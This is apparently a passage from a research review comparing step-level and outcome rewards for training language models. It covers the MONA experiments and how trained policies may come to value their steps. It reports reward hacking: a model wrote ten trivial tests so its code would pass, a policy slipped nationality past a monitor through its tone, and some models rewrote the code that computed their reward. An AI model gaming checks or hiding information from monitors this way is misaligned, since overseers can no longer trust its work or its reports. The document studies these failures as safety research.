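The policy trained only on step rewards got the most answers right, but its working was the least valid. The paper's results table shows this, although the abstract states the opposite about validity. The policy often repeated itself or digressed before returning to the right calculation, and GPT-4o found many contradictions in its longer solutions. A small reward for the answer seems to have prevented much of this.

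These figures are tentative because the validity and length measurements cover only 45 questions and each policy had one training run. On those questions, 64% of the step-trained policy's steps matched the reference, compared with 77% for the answer-trained policy. Training directly on the proportion of matching steps should have raised it, so either the 45 questions are unrepresentative or the training and test measurements differ.

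*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) also rewards agreement with a reference solution. With answer checks alone, the model did worse than before reinforcement learning on abductive problems, which require reasoning from observations back to an explanation. Giving the reference match a weight of 20% was enough to reverse the drop.

### Step scores as a filter

Learned step scores are riskier than reference matches because the policy can find text that the scorer overrates. One response is to keep retraining the scorer. PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), does this without any step labels. It trains a second language model $\pi_\phi$ on whether finished solutions were right, and rewards each token $y_t$ by comparing that model with a fixed reference model:

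$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\beta$ scales the token rewards, which add up to the model's score for the whole solution. The rewards therefore divide an outcome prediction among the tokens. Retraining on fresh answers keeps that prediction current, but the model learns which steps are valid only from those answers. Ye and colleagues criticise the approach for lacking accurate process scores.

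Another method keeps the scorer fixed and uses it only to select training solutions. The scorer is the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on labels where rollouts and an AI judge agreed. The policy generates more solutions than the trainer needs, and among those with correct answers, the trainer keeps the ones with the highest average step scores. The reward still comes from checking the final answer, so step scores affect which correct solutions enter the training batch but not the rewards they receive.

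The table compares this filter with answer checks alone and with a blend that adds the average step score to the reward. The figures are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Answer checks | Blend | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% |

Under the blend, the policy's responses quickly lost almost all their variety and grew longer and more repetitive. The damage was worst for Llama, whose writing differs most from the Qwen solutions the scorer was built on. When wrong solutions were also filtered by step score, the larger Qwen policy reached 51.7%, but Llama fell to 22.7%, lower than with answer checks alone.

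The filter's effect on the steps is harder to judge. Among solutions that reached the right answer, Claude found flawed reasoning in 6% of the filtered policy's, compared with 8% for the policy trained with answer checks alone. Ye and colleagues also sampled eight endings from each step, on problems that both policies had solved. The success rates were between 9% and 37% higher for the filtered policy, depending on the benchmark. They treat this as a sign of better reasoning, but these rates measure how often a step leads to a right answer, not whether the step is valid.

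### Step scores as a fallback

GRPO learns nothing from the reward when every attempt at a problem fails, because no attempt scores higher than the others. In *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), the smaller policy failed every attempt on 46% of MATH problems, and still did on 40% after one pass through the data. Their method uses step scores only for these problems. If any of the eight attempts succeeds, training uses the answer check alone.

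The scorer is again the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A step's credit is the sum of the scores from that step onwards, standardised against all the steps in the group. To find out which part of the method mattered, Agrawal and colleagues also tried the step scores without the gate, and a simpler version that multiplies them into one score per solution. Averaging their results for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy over six benchmarks, with equal weights, gives:

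| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer checks, standard GRPO | 24.8% |
| Answer checks, a corrected version of GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, all problems | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| Summed step scores, all problems | 21.7% |
| Summed step scores, only when all attempts fail (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Most of the benefit comes from using step scores only on problems where the answer check is uninformative. The gate raises the product version's result from 10.0% to 26.7%, and switching from the product to the sum adds another point. The paper's headline gain of about 20% is an average of relative improvements. VeriGate gains 3.0 percentage points over standard GRPO, with about 70% of that coming from one benchmark, AMC. It gains only 1.2 points over the corrected version of GRPO, which uses no step scores. For the 7-billion-parameter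 policy, the gain over GRPO is 1.6 points.

Summing the scores may also bring back the incentive to pad. Suppose one failed attempt has four lines, another restates the question in twelve, and every line scores 0.95. Each line's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later lines, so the average credit over the sixteen lines is 5.2. The first line of the short attempt gets only 3.8, so training makes all four of its lines less likely, while the first seven lines of the long attempt are above average and become more likely. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all the credits for a problem together does not affect their method, but this proof does not cover adding lines to one attempt.

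The steps were checked mainly with other scorers. When the reward was the product of step scores on problems the policy had never solved, the scores rose quickly but accuracy stayed flat. High-scoring wrong solutions were longer than low-scoring ones and overused certain stock words. The Qwen scorer gave these policies' solutions an average of 0.51, but Math-Shepherd's scorer, which was not used in training, gave them 0.03. For VeriGate, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14.

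Agrawal and colleagues conclude that VeriGate improved the reasoning. It clearly exploited the Qwen scorer less. Math-Shepherd's scorer also gave VeriGate a higher score, but that scorer learned from rollout labels, so its score is a prediction of success. The answers didn't confirm that prediction, since both policies got fewer than 2% of them right in this test.

### Rewards for reaching known points

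A trainer with a reference solution can reward progress along it. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, break the reference into intermediate results and reward each segment of the policy's solution for the new ones it reaches. If $\phi(s)$ is the number of reference points reached by prefix $s$, the reward for a segment is

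$$\phi(s_{h+1}) - \phi(s_h)$$

The policy gets no reward for restating the question, however often it does so. Reaching the final answer counts as reaching every point, so the policy isn't penalised for taking a different route. Like a human label, the score doesn't depend on how good the policy is, but like a forecast, it rewards getting closer to the answer.

The rewards add up to the number of points reached by the end, so failed solutions keep partial credit that potential-based shaping would remove. Fu and colleagues prove that the best policies are still the same as under answer checks, provided some policy can reach the answer every time.

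The method was tested on synthetic word problems that need chains of 8, 16 or 24 links. A 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on each signal for the same number of tokens. Gemini judged which points a solution had reached. For comparison, Gemini also provided an ordinary process reward by judging whether each segment was logically consistent.

| Reward | 8 links | 16 links | 24 links |
|---|---|---|---|
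| Before training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Answer checks | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical consistency | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Reference points | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

This is one of the few direct comparisons between a correctness reward and a progress reward, and the progress reward did much better. It had an advantage, because only it used the reference solution. Still, the consistency reward also did much worse than answer checks on the short problems, where neither used the reference solution.

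The advantage shrinks when the policy gets some answers right, because answer checks then give it some reward. After training on real competition-style problems, the policy rewarded for reference points scored 53.5% on AIME 2025 and 37.9% on HMMT 2025, another school competition. The policy trained with answer checks scored 56.0% and 35.4%.

Fu and colleagues trained two policies on problems that the starting model almost never solved, one with a limit of 8,000 tokens per solution and the other with 4,000, then tested both at 16,000. Unexpectedly, the policy trained with the longer limit learned to guess an answer and stop early, and did worse than the other. They suspect that 8,000 tokens left just enough room for an occasional success, which made rushing worthwhile. At 4,000 tokens no attempt could succeed, so all the reward came from intermediate points.

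A similar idea failed in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, where one of the unsuccessful step rewards checked intermediate values by rule. The experiments used Qwen models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, and one task was to calculate the price of a dish from a chain of equations. The paper gives no figures for its step rewards and doesn't test human labels.

A difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. In half of the price problems, one equation was missing and the right answer was "Unknown". Under GRPO with answer checks, all three models learned to reply "Unknown" to every problem, which is right half the time and needs no reasoning. Adding a complete reference solution to each group of attempts, as if the policy had written it, got the models to work through the equations and raised accuracy to between 61% and 99%, depending on the model.

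## When a bad step leads to a good score

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the system's designers would reject if they understood it. In mathematics a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer, but in other tasks it can raise the score. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model to solve programming problems in two steps. The model wrote ten tests and then the code, and its reward for the code depended on how many of its own tests the code passed. On a sorting problem, it learned to write the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then to write code that passed every test by returning the list unchanged.

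A step here is a whole response, such as a set of ten tests, not a single line. Reward hacking also occurs outside such staged experiments. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites external evaluators who found it in frontier reasoning models that use tools, including OpenAI's o3.

### How credit reaches the tests

Suppose the outcome reward is 1 if the code passes all ten tests and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the policy writes trivial tests 10% of the time and always passes them, and otherwise writes thorough tests and passes them 60% of the time. The value of the problem is then $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.64$. The table compares the credit that the test-writing step gets from an accurate critic and from one that predicts 0.64 regardless of the tests.

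| Critic | Trivial tests | Thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, $\lambda = 0$ | +0.36 | −0.04 |
| Always 0.64, $\lambda = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0.64, full returns | +0.36 on average | −0.04 on average |

The accurate critic's estimate jumps to 1.00 once the policy has written trivial tests, before it writes any code. The estimate is correct, because those tests do lead to a full score. The update then makes trivial tests more likely.

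The critic gives 0.64 whatever the tests are, so at $\lambda = 0$ all the credit for a passing solution goes to the code. Full returns carry credit back to the tests, but noisily. Thorough tests followed by passing code also get +0.36, so the difference between the tests appears only over many attempts.

A poor critic therefore delays an exploit that needs setting up, but it delays honest planning for the same reason, so it is a weak safeguard. Better value estimates, such as those from the fresh rollouts in VinePPO, should speed up both. This conclusion comes from the arithmetic, since Farquhar and colleagues did not vary the critic's accuracy.

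The transcripts show the exploit developing gradually. One problem asked for code to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a string. After 300 to 400 updates, the policy wrote mostly correct code, but its tests contained only single words and an empty string. By about 500 updates, it typically repeated one trivial test ten times, and later its code just returned a constant.

### The case for judging steps

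In a 2022 essay for Ought, a research organisation, Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for building AI systems out of steps that people understand and supervise directly. Together with an argument about tampering from Uesato and colleagues, their case runs as follows:

1. Practical outcome measures are proxies, so a policy can score well on them by doing something bad.
2. Training on outcomes reinforces the steps that led to a high score, including steps whose effects nobody noticed.
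3. People can judge whether a step makes sense before they see its results.
4. If that judgement is the step's only reward, its later effects can't change what it earns.
5. Training then gives the policy no reason to take a step because it will corrupt a later measurement.

Stuhlmüller and Byun support the third premise with the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood the parts and the deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. A business adviser could likewise learn from decisions that look good to a supervisor beforehand rather than from those that turned out to be profitable.

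For the fourth premise, the tampering argument, Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant that can shift its users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. If the reward is total user satisfaction, training reinforces the shift. If users rate each action separately, the assistant can still change their preferences, but the action that changes them earns no reward from the users' later satisfaction. The usual alternative is to watch for tampering and penalise it. Uesato and colleagues object that this works only if people can detect the tampering, and it is hard to tell whether a system has influenced somebody's preferences.

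Lightman and colleagues add that process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas outcome supervision uses results as a stand-in for good behaviour. They also say that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance developers give up to make a system safer, so a negative one means the safer method also works better. But they never trained the solver on step scores, so their result shows only that there is no tax on choosing among mathematical solutions, where a program can check the answer anyway. They acknowledge that nobody knows how far the result extends beyond mathematics.

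### Rejecting the step and cutting off its later effects

The phrase "process supervision" can cover two different protections. One is that the rater rejects the bad step. The other is that nothing that happens later reaches the step's reward. Suppose the rating for the tests is worth up to 0.1, as in the MONA experiment, and the later score is worth up to 1. The total credit for each kind of test, before subtracting a baseline, is then:

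| Rater's view of trivial tests | Later score counts? | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects them | Yes | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Rejects them | No | 0.10 | 0 |
| Accepts them | Yes | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Accepts them | No | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When the later score counts, trivial tests earn a higher total even if the rater rejects them, because they lose 0.1 in the rating and gain 0.4 in the score. Making the rating worth more than 0.4 would reverse this, but only if the rater spots the problem. When the later score doesn't count, a rater who misses the problem gives trivial and thorough tests the same rating, so training favours neither.

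Uesato and colleagues used both protections when they trained their solver on step scores. They treated each step as its own episode, so a step got no credit for what followed. They also separated the step scores from outcomes, though not completely, because their process reward model started from an outcome model. In the runs that summed scores learned from human labels, Cheng and colleagues kept the final answer out of the step scores but gave each step credit for all the scores after it. Training this way can still reward a step for making later steps easier to score well on.

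### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

Farquhar and colleagues call their training method MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. MONA replaces that value with an overseer's approval:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\big]$$

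Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. This approval term is a forecast, like a critic's estimate, but it is based on the overseer's understanding of the action, whereas a critic learns from the rewards that followed similar actions.

A critic can still be used within a step. Byrnes's *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* describes a version of the same idea in which temporal-difference updates run freely while the AI works out what to propose, but don't reach back into the previous step. The AI could spend hours on reasoning that nobody can follow, as long as it can't act on the outside world during that time.

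Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards in each. In the programming task, a language model rated the tests for validity and correctness but ignored how much they covered, so it accepted trivial tests. Ordinary training got a higher measured reward than MONA, but its code did worse on thorough held-out tests. Both policies had tried the exploit during training, but only the ordinary one learned it. This held over ten runs of each method, although the starting model was artificially weakened by a prompt telling it to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement.

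The second task was to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. The model first summarised the application, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With rewards of +1 and −1, a policy that ignores nationality can earn an average reward of at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

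Ordinary training beat that limit and rarely triggered the monitor. The policy had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more harshly when the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its reward fell sharply. MONA's policy scored close to 0.4, and the same change had no effect on it. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, which rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary policy still conveyed it through tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. More generally, penalising visible reasoning can make it less informative, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that advanced agents may hide their intentions in very long reasoning to escape monitoring.

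The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, earning twice the reward. The researchers calculated values exactly, passing them back one move at a time. With a horizon of one move, which is MONA, the agent pushed one box in as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. Only the horizon changed, which is good evidence that passing value backwards causes the exploit.

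Approval in the grid was unusually good because it came from the value function of an ideal policy. Adding noise to the approval made the one-move agent behave as intended less consistently, but even with a lot of noise, an agent with some longer horizon performed well without cheating. MONA also trained the cheating out of an agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the exploit.

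Another experiment, with two agents bidding in auctions, was inconclusive. Ordinary training was supposed to teach the agents to collude, but they never settled on collusion, so the experiment could not test whether MONA would prevent it.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the data released with the original work to recompute the comparison between ordinary PPO training and MONA. With ordinary PPO, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it cheated in 0% and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with scores from two small classifiers, one predicting the intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It was trained for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in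 the original, and an agent that fails most of the time has little opportunity to cheat. The pilot therefore can't show whether learned approval is safe.

### Steps that only look good

MONA removes the incentive to set up later rewards, but the policy still gains from anything that raises the approval its current step receives. In the programming task, it could write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected output. MONA doesn't discourage this because the exploit needs only one step.

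Learned judges are vulnerable to the same problem. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes models that insert transition words and logical markers to imitate rigorous reasoning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes agents that call a tool to satisfy a required procedure but don't really use what it returns.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that a single response is usually easier to check than a plan spread over several responses, and that developers should make steps small enough to evaluate accurately. If the tests and the code counted as one step, MONA would no longer separate the exploit from its reward.

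Byrnes agrees that careful audits would still train an AI to propose steps that look better than they are. He says Holden Karnofsky, whose version of the proposal he is describing, replied that this isn't the kind of habit that leads to an AI escaping human control, and he accepts that. This addresses the worry about catastrophe, but exaggerated quality would still be a problem for people who rely on the work.

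A step might also interfere with the rating process. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), which Uesato and colleagues cite as a formal version of their argument, addresses this by collecting feedback on a separately sampled action instead of the one the agent takes. If the action taken corrupts the rating process, it corrupts the sampled action's rating and gains nothing itself. However, an action that merely sounds good can still earn approval.

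Another option is to look for exploits directly. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) prompts a language model to rate each response from 0 to 10 for reward hacking, which includes meeting the success criteria without solving the task. Such a judge could plausibly catch the code that recognises its test inputs, but it can penalise only what it detects, which is the limit Uesato and colleagues identified.

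### Good steps that people don't recognise

In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could learn such a move, because an overseer would not have approved it. Uesato and colleagues give the more practical example of computer chip design, where a program can score a finished layout by its area and power consumption, but judging each placement takes detailed expert knowledge.

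Overseers can recognize a good plan without being able to produce it themselves, and the policy can explain its steps to them, although explanations also give it more room to persuade. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value function of an expert policy, the best policy under MONA does at least as well as the expert, so MONA can do better than imitation. Because the theorem defines success by the specified reward, it shows that MONA can be capable but doesn't show whether that reward is the right one.

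Byrnes expects the loss of capability to be very large, possibly so large that a powerful AI trained this way could do nothing of significance. He assumes a future AI built around an actor, a critic and a model of the world, and says his argument may not apply to language models. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will normally earn less measured reward than ordinary training. In 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time, which they thought could do only limited harm.

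Stuhlmüller and Byun also see a commercial difficulty. Developers can almost always improve a single metric by training the whole system on it, but the parts then soon lose their separate meanings. A developer who gives up some measured performance for steps that people understand would have to keep resisting such training while competitors used it.

### Approval that follows results

An overseer can decide which steps to approve by checking how they turn out. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. They passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model, had it make the loan decision, and used the resulting reward as approval for the summary. Although the training was still myopic, the approval now depended on the outcome. The policy soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, because tone influenced the frozen model's decisions.

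Other sources of approval depend on outcomes to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safest to ask whether the action would help the overseer finish the task themselves. They expect that the best choice will often be the overseer's own prediction of how useful the action is, made without seeing what the agent does next. A prediction market could make better forecasts, but traders might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high reward without saying why. The overseer would then approve the exploit without understanding it. In the most outcome-dependent case, the overseer watches the whole episode and passes back the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

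Process reward models trained on rollout labels belong near that end, despite their name. Their labels record how often the solution goes on to score well, so any flaw in the score carries over to them. In the programming example, trivial tests get a soft label of 1.00 and thorough tests about 0.60. A hard label from eight rollouts would be positive for both almost every time. But on a problem where the policy passes thorough tests only 5% of the time, thorough tests get a positive hard label 34% of the time, while trivial tests always get one. The labels therefore favour the exploit most strongly on problems the policy rarely solves honestly.

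Training each step only on its own score doesn't help if the score comes from rollouts, because the label already reflects the later result. Farquhar and colleagues rule out such labels for this reason, citing Math-Shepherd among others. Setlur and colleagues' progress bonus has the same weakness, because trivial tests also raise the prover's chance of success. Zhang and colleagues kept only the labels on which rollouts and an AI judge agreed. This filter would remove the trivial tests only if the judge checked coverage, which the judge in the MONA experiment did not do.

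## Whether the trained model values the steps themselves

When training ends, nobody rewards the policy for its steps any more, and some of those steps may stop being useful. To say that a policy "values" a step can mean four different things. Take the line "Let me check this", which reasoning models often write after reaching an answer:

- The process reward model gives the line a high score.
- The critic predicts a high reward after it.
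- The policy writes it often.
- The policy would keep writing it even if checking no longer helped.

Only frequent use and persistence can be properties of the deployed policy. Process reward models and critics are usually separate networks that developers don't deploy after training. A developer who uses a process reward model to rank answers does deploy it, but it still isn't part of the policy. Some implementations build the critic as an extra output layer on the policy's network. Training the critic then also changes the layers underneath, and those changes remain when the extra layer is removed.

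### Ends and means

One hypothesis is that a policy trained on step labels might come to treat checking its work as an end in itself, because the labels reward checking as a good step, whereas a policy trained with a critic might treat it only as a means, because the critic credits checking only for the reward that follows.

The update rule gives little reason to think that a policy trained on a rater's judgments would value the steps themselves more than one trained on a critic's predictions. Both signals enter the update as a number that multiplies the same gradient, so a credit of +0.3 for a checking step changes the parameters in the same way whether a rater or a critic supplied it. Two copies of a policy that sampled the same steps and got the same credits would end up identical. Any difference must come from which steps each signal reinforced, and in which contexts.

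*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes an experiment showing that such differences can last. In each of sixteen pairs, two identical copies of a small language model carried out the same actions and got the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in every pair.

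Suppose a policy has drafted an answer that has an 80% chance of being right. It can give that answer now or check it first. Checking corrects half of the wrong drafts and never makes a right one wrong. A correctness label gives 1 to a valid check or a right final answer, and 0 to a wrong final answer. The table shows how much more credit the policy gets for checking than for stopping.

| Signal | Draft right | Draft wrong | Average |
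|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecast of success | 0 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Correctness labels, each step credited alone | 0 | +1 | +0.2 |
| Correctness labels, summed over later steps | +1 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Judge that fails needless checks, each step credited alone | −1 | +1 | −0.6 |

The forecast and the separately credited labels both favour checking only when the draft is wrong. Summed labels favour checking every draft, because each check adds a point. If the policy can't tell right drafts from wrong ones, it learns from the average effect of checking across all drafts. Training on an accurate forecast then leads it to check every draft, even though at least 80% of those checks change nothing.

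A policy can keep taking a step that a critic reinforced purely as a means, even after the step stops being useful. Suppose the policy improves until every draft is right. The critic then predicts the same outcome whether the policy checks the draft or stops, so checking gets zero credit. But zero credit doesn't weaken a habit that earlier updates built, so the policy could go on checking indefinitely unless something else, such as a length penalty, favours stopping.

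### Reward as a cause and as a goal

Turner (2022) argues more generally in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we can't infer what a trained agent wants from its reward. In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to put the trash there, such as those for grabbing trash in view. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it has no particular reason to press it, because training never strengthened that behavior.

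Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both, and argues that methods such as PPO won't normally produce one. Training that selects for high reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the rewarded goal is the only red object around, training favors an agent that seeks red things as much as one that seeks reward. Evolution likewise selected for reproductive fitness without producing people who mainly pursue it.

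This argument undermines both halves of the ends-and-means hypothesis, because labels needn't make a policy value the labelled steps, and a critic's forecasts needn't teach it what its steps are for. Turner also points out that theorems about reaching an optimal policy assume more exploration than real training provides. Proofs that advantages leave the optimal policy unchanged therefore don't show how an imperfect policy will treat a useless step.

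Critics reply that a policy gradient method can produce a policy that does track reward. Suppose a network must choose left or right, and only left is rewarded. A network without memory learns to choose left, and keeps doing so if the reward later moves to right. A network that receives its past rewards as input, and was trained on many such swaps, switches to right after a few failures, even with its parameters frozen. The training algorithm can be the same in both cases. By analogy, a policy is more likely to stop checking when it should if its training included problems on which checking didn't increase reward.

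Turner later limited the claim to methods like PPO, which don't plan with a model of the world, and says in the essay that it doesn't analyse the effect of pretraining a language model. That gap matters here because a language model has read about examiners and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. It may already reason about what a grader wants, and training can strengthen that reasoning.

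*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats this as a question of which motivations lead to behaviour that training reinforces. A policy that wants right answers, a policy that wants a grader's approval and a policy with a separate habit for each kind of problem could all write the same steps in training. The paper's model also allows for a policy that is motivated to take an action for its own sake.

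It also describes how a means might become an end. Parts of a motivation that never affect behaviour in training may fade. If checking was always worthwhile during training, the condition "only if this helps" never changed what the policy did, so the policy may have lost it. Varied training discourages such narrow habits, because they fail in new situations where a more general motivation would succeed.

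Reward hacking doesn't show what motivates a policy. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that people often fail to separate the behaviour from the motivation behind it. A policy that writes ten trivial tests might be seeking reward or the appearance of success, or it might be repeating what worked. There is little direct evidence of models seeking the reward itself. Schulz and Scheuber describe one study that trained language models on a series of tasks where they could get the reward without doing the task. The models later rewrote a mock-up of the code that computed their reward, but only rarely.

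### The comparison with animals

In animals, a step towards a reward can become rewarding itself. In 1997 the neuroscientists Schultz, Dayan and Montague described how dopamine neurons in monkeys fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a signal regularly came before the juice, the neurons fired in response to the signal instead, and their firing dropped if the juice did not arrive. A TD error follows the same pattern. A signal that predicts reward can also reinforce new behaviour, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. For example, a rat will learn to press a lever that does nothing but switch on a light previously paired with food.

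A critic likewise reinforces a promising step before any reward arrives, but the analogy with animals no longer holds once developers discard the critic. An animal keeps making predictions after it has learned, so if the light stops leading to food, the animal expects less and the light loses its attraction. A deployed policy with frozen parameters has no such correction. *Two notions of a goal* notes that after deployment, an agent with a training cut-off chooses actions without learning, while people do both at the same time. A useless habit could therefore last longer in a frozen policy than in a rat, whichever signal trained the policy.

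### Forecasts inside the policy

The policy may have learned forecasts of its own, which would remain after the critic is removed. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for such forecasts with a probe, a small network that estimates a quantity from a model's internal activations. They trained the probe by temporal differences to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The probe needed less than 1% of the neurons in a layer, and they call these value neurons.

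Before the model had written anything, the prediction's average AUC was 0.67 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.62 from the length of the question alone. By the end of the response, the AUC was mostly above 0.8. Value neurons also appeared in Llama 3.1, which Meta tuned without a critic, so a model can develop them without a critic in training.

Setting 1% of these neurons to zero in a single early layer of a 7-billion-parameter model cut accuracy on competition problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Zeroing the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. In one test, recall of facts barely changed while performance on reasoning tasks dropped. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with ones that have very large activations. The results show that the model needs these neurons to reason, but they don't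 show that it uses a forecast to choose its next step.

Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to predict changes in the forecast (TD errors), which they estimated from rollouts. They called the neurons it relied on "dopamine neurons". When they used the probe to choose among four candidate steps at a time, average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. But they trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs that changed the estimated chance of success by more than 0.3, and most steps change it much less.

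Other results suggest that step-by-step forecasts are hard to find. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their probe predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUC of 0.81, but a classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model checked or backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78.

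They also tried to find the step after which a solution could no longer recover. For the smaller model, a probe trained on this task did worse in all ten runs than a rule that used the solution's length to guess a late step. The average of five such probes did better than the rule under one of two training settings. Two other probes, trained differently on the same activations, ranked two kinds of failure in opposite orders, so a probe's results depend partly on how researchers train it.

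The policy therefore probably contains some information about whether it will succeed. There is much less evidence that it keeps a running estimate like a critic's, and none of these experiments shows it dropping a step because of an internal forecast that the step is useless.

### Making a useful step useless

Psychologists use a test called outcome devaluation to find out whether an animal acts for the sake of a result. Adams and Dickinson introduced it in 1981 with rats that had learned to press a lever for food. They made the food unpleasant by pairing it with lithium chloride, which causes illness, then gave the rats the lever again without any food. A rat that presses less is acting for the food, which makes its pressing goal-directed, while one that keeps pressing as before is acting from habit. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that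 the food is withheld because a rat that tasted it again could newly learn that pressing is no longer worthwhile.

It is unclear how much training it takes to form a habit. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a series of studies in which animals responded to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. However, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many other studies found no habit even after extensive training. According to Schulz and Scheuber, five attempts to create habits in people by overtraining all failed.

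*Predictive representations* (2024), like much other research, describes goal-directed control as planning with a model of the world and habit as learning without one. PPO also learns without such a model, but it may still produce more than habits, since a language model can write out what a step would achieve before taking it. Schulz and Scheuber cite a study in which GPT-3 showed signs of planning.

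Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation test for AI agents. One copy of an agent gets brief training and an identical copy gets long training. The experimenters then remove the reward or tell the agent that it is worthless, and test it without feedback. The same design can compare training signals:

1. Train one copy of a model on correctness labels and another with a critic, and leave a third copy untrained, because language models may check their work before any reinforcement learning.
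2. Adjust the training so that the two trained copies check equally often.
3. Freeze all three and give them drafts that a reliable program has certified as right, which makes checking useless. In a separate condition, leave the drafts uncertified but say that nobody will grade the steps.

The two conditions separate three reasons for checking.

| Why the policy checks | Certified draft, steps graded | Uncertified draft, steps not graded |
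|---|---|---|
| To get the answer right | Stops | Continues |
| To win a grader's approval | Continues | Stops |
| From habit, or as an end in itself | Continues | Continues |

On the ends-and-means hypothesis, the label-trained copy should continue in both conditions, while the critic-trained copy should stop when the draft is certified. If contexts matter instead, the copies should differ only where the signals reinforced different things. The checking example allows a direct test, because halving the separately credited labels gives checking the same advantage over stopping as the accurate forecast does, whether the draft is right or wrong. The ends-and-means hypothesis still predicts that the two copies will differ, while the update rule predicts that they won't.

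Researchers could test whether a policy checks out of habit or values checking for its own sake by borrowing a method from work on conditioned reinforcement. They would let the policy choose between a problem that has already been certified and one that still needs checking. A policy that valued checking itself would choose the unchecked problem, while a policy that checked only out of habit would have no reason to prefer it.

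A policy might also keep checking because it doesn't understand or trust the certificate. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out more generally that consistent failure may reflect limited ability instead of a missing goal. Researchers would need to show beforehand that the model can rely on a certificate in another task.

Schulz and Scheuber add another control, an untrained copy that is given a description of the training. If that copy behaves the same way, the trained model's behaviour may only reflect what it learned from text about habits and rewards. They also argue that behaviour alone proves little, and recommend switching off the internal pathway thought to carry the habit. Value neurons would be a poor target, because removing them destroys most of the model's ability to reason.

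### Habits that outlast their use

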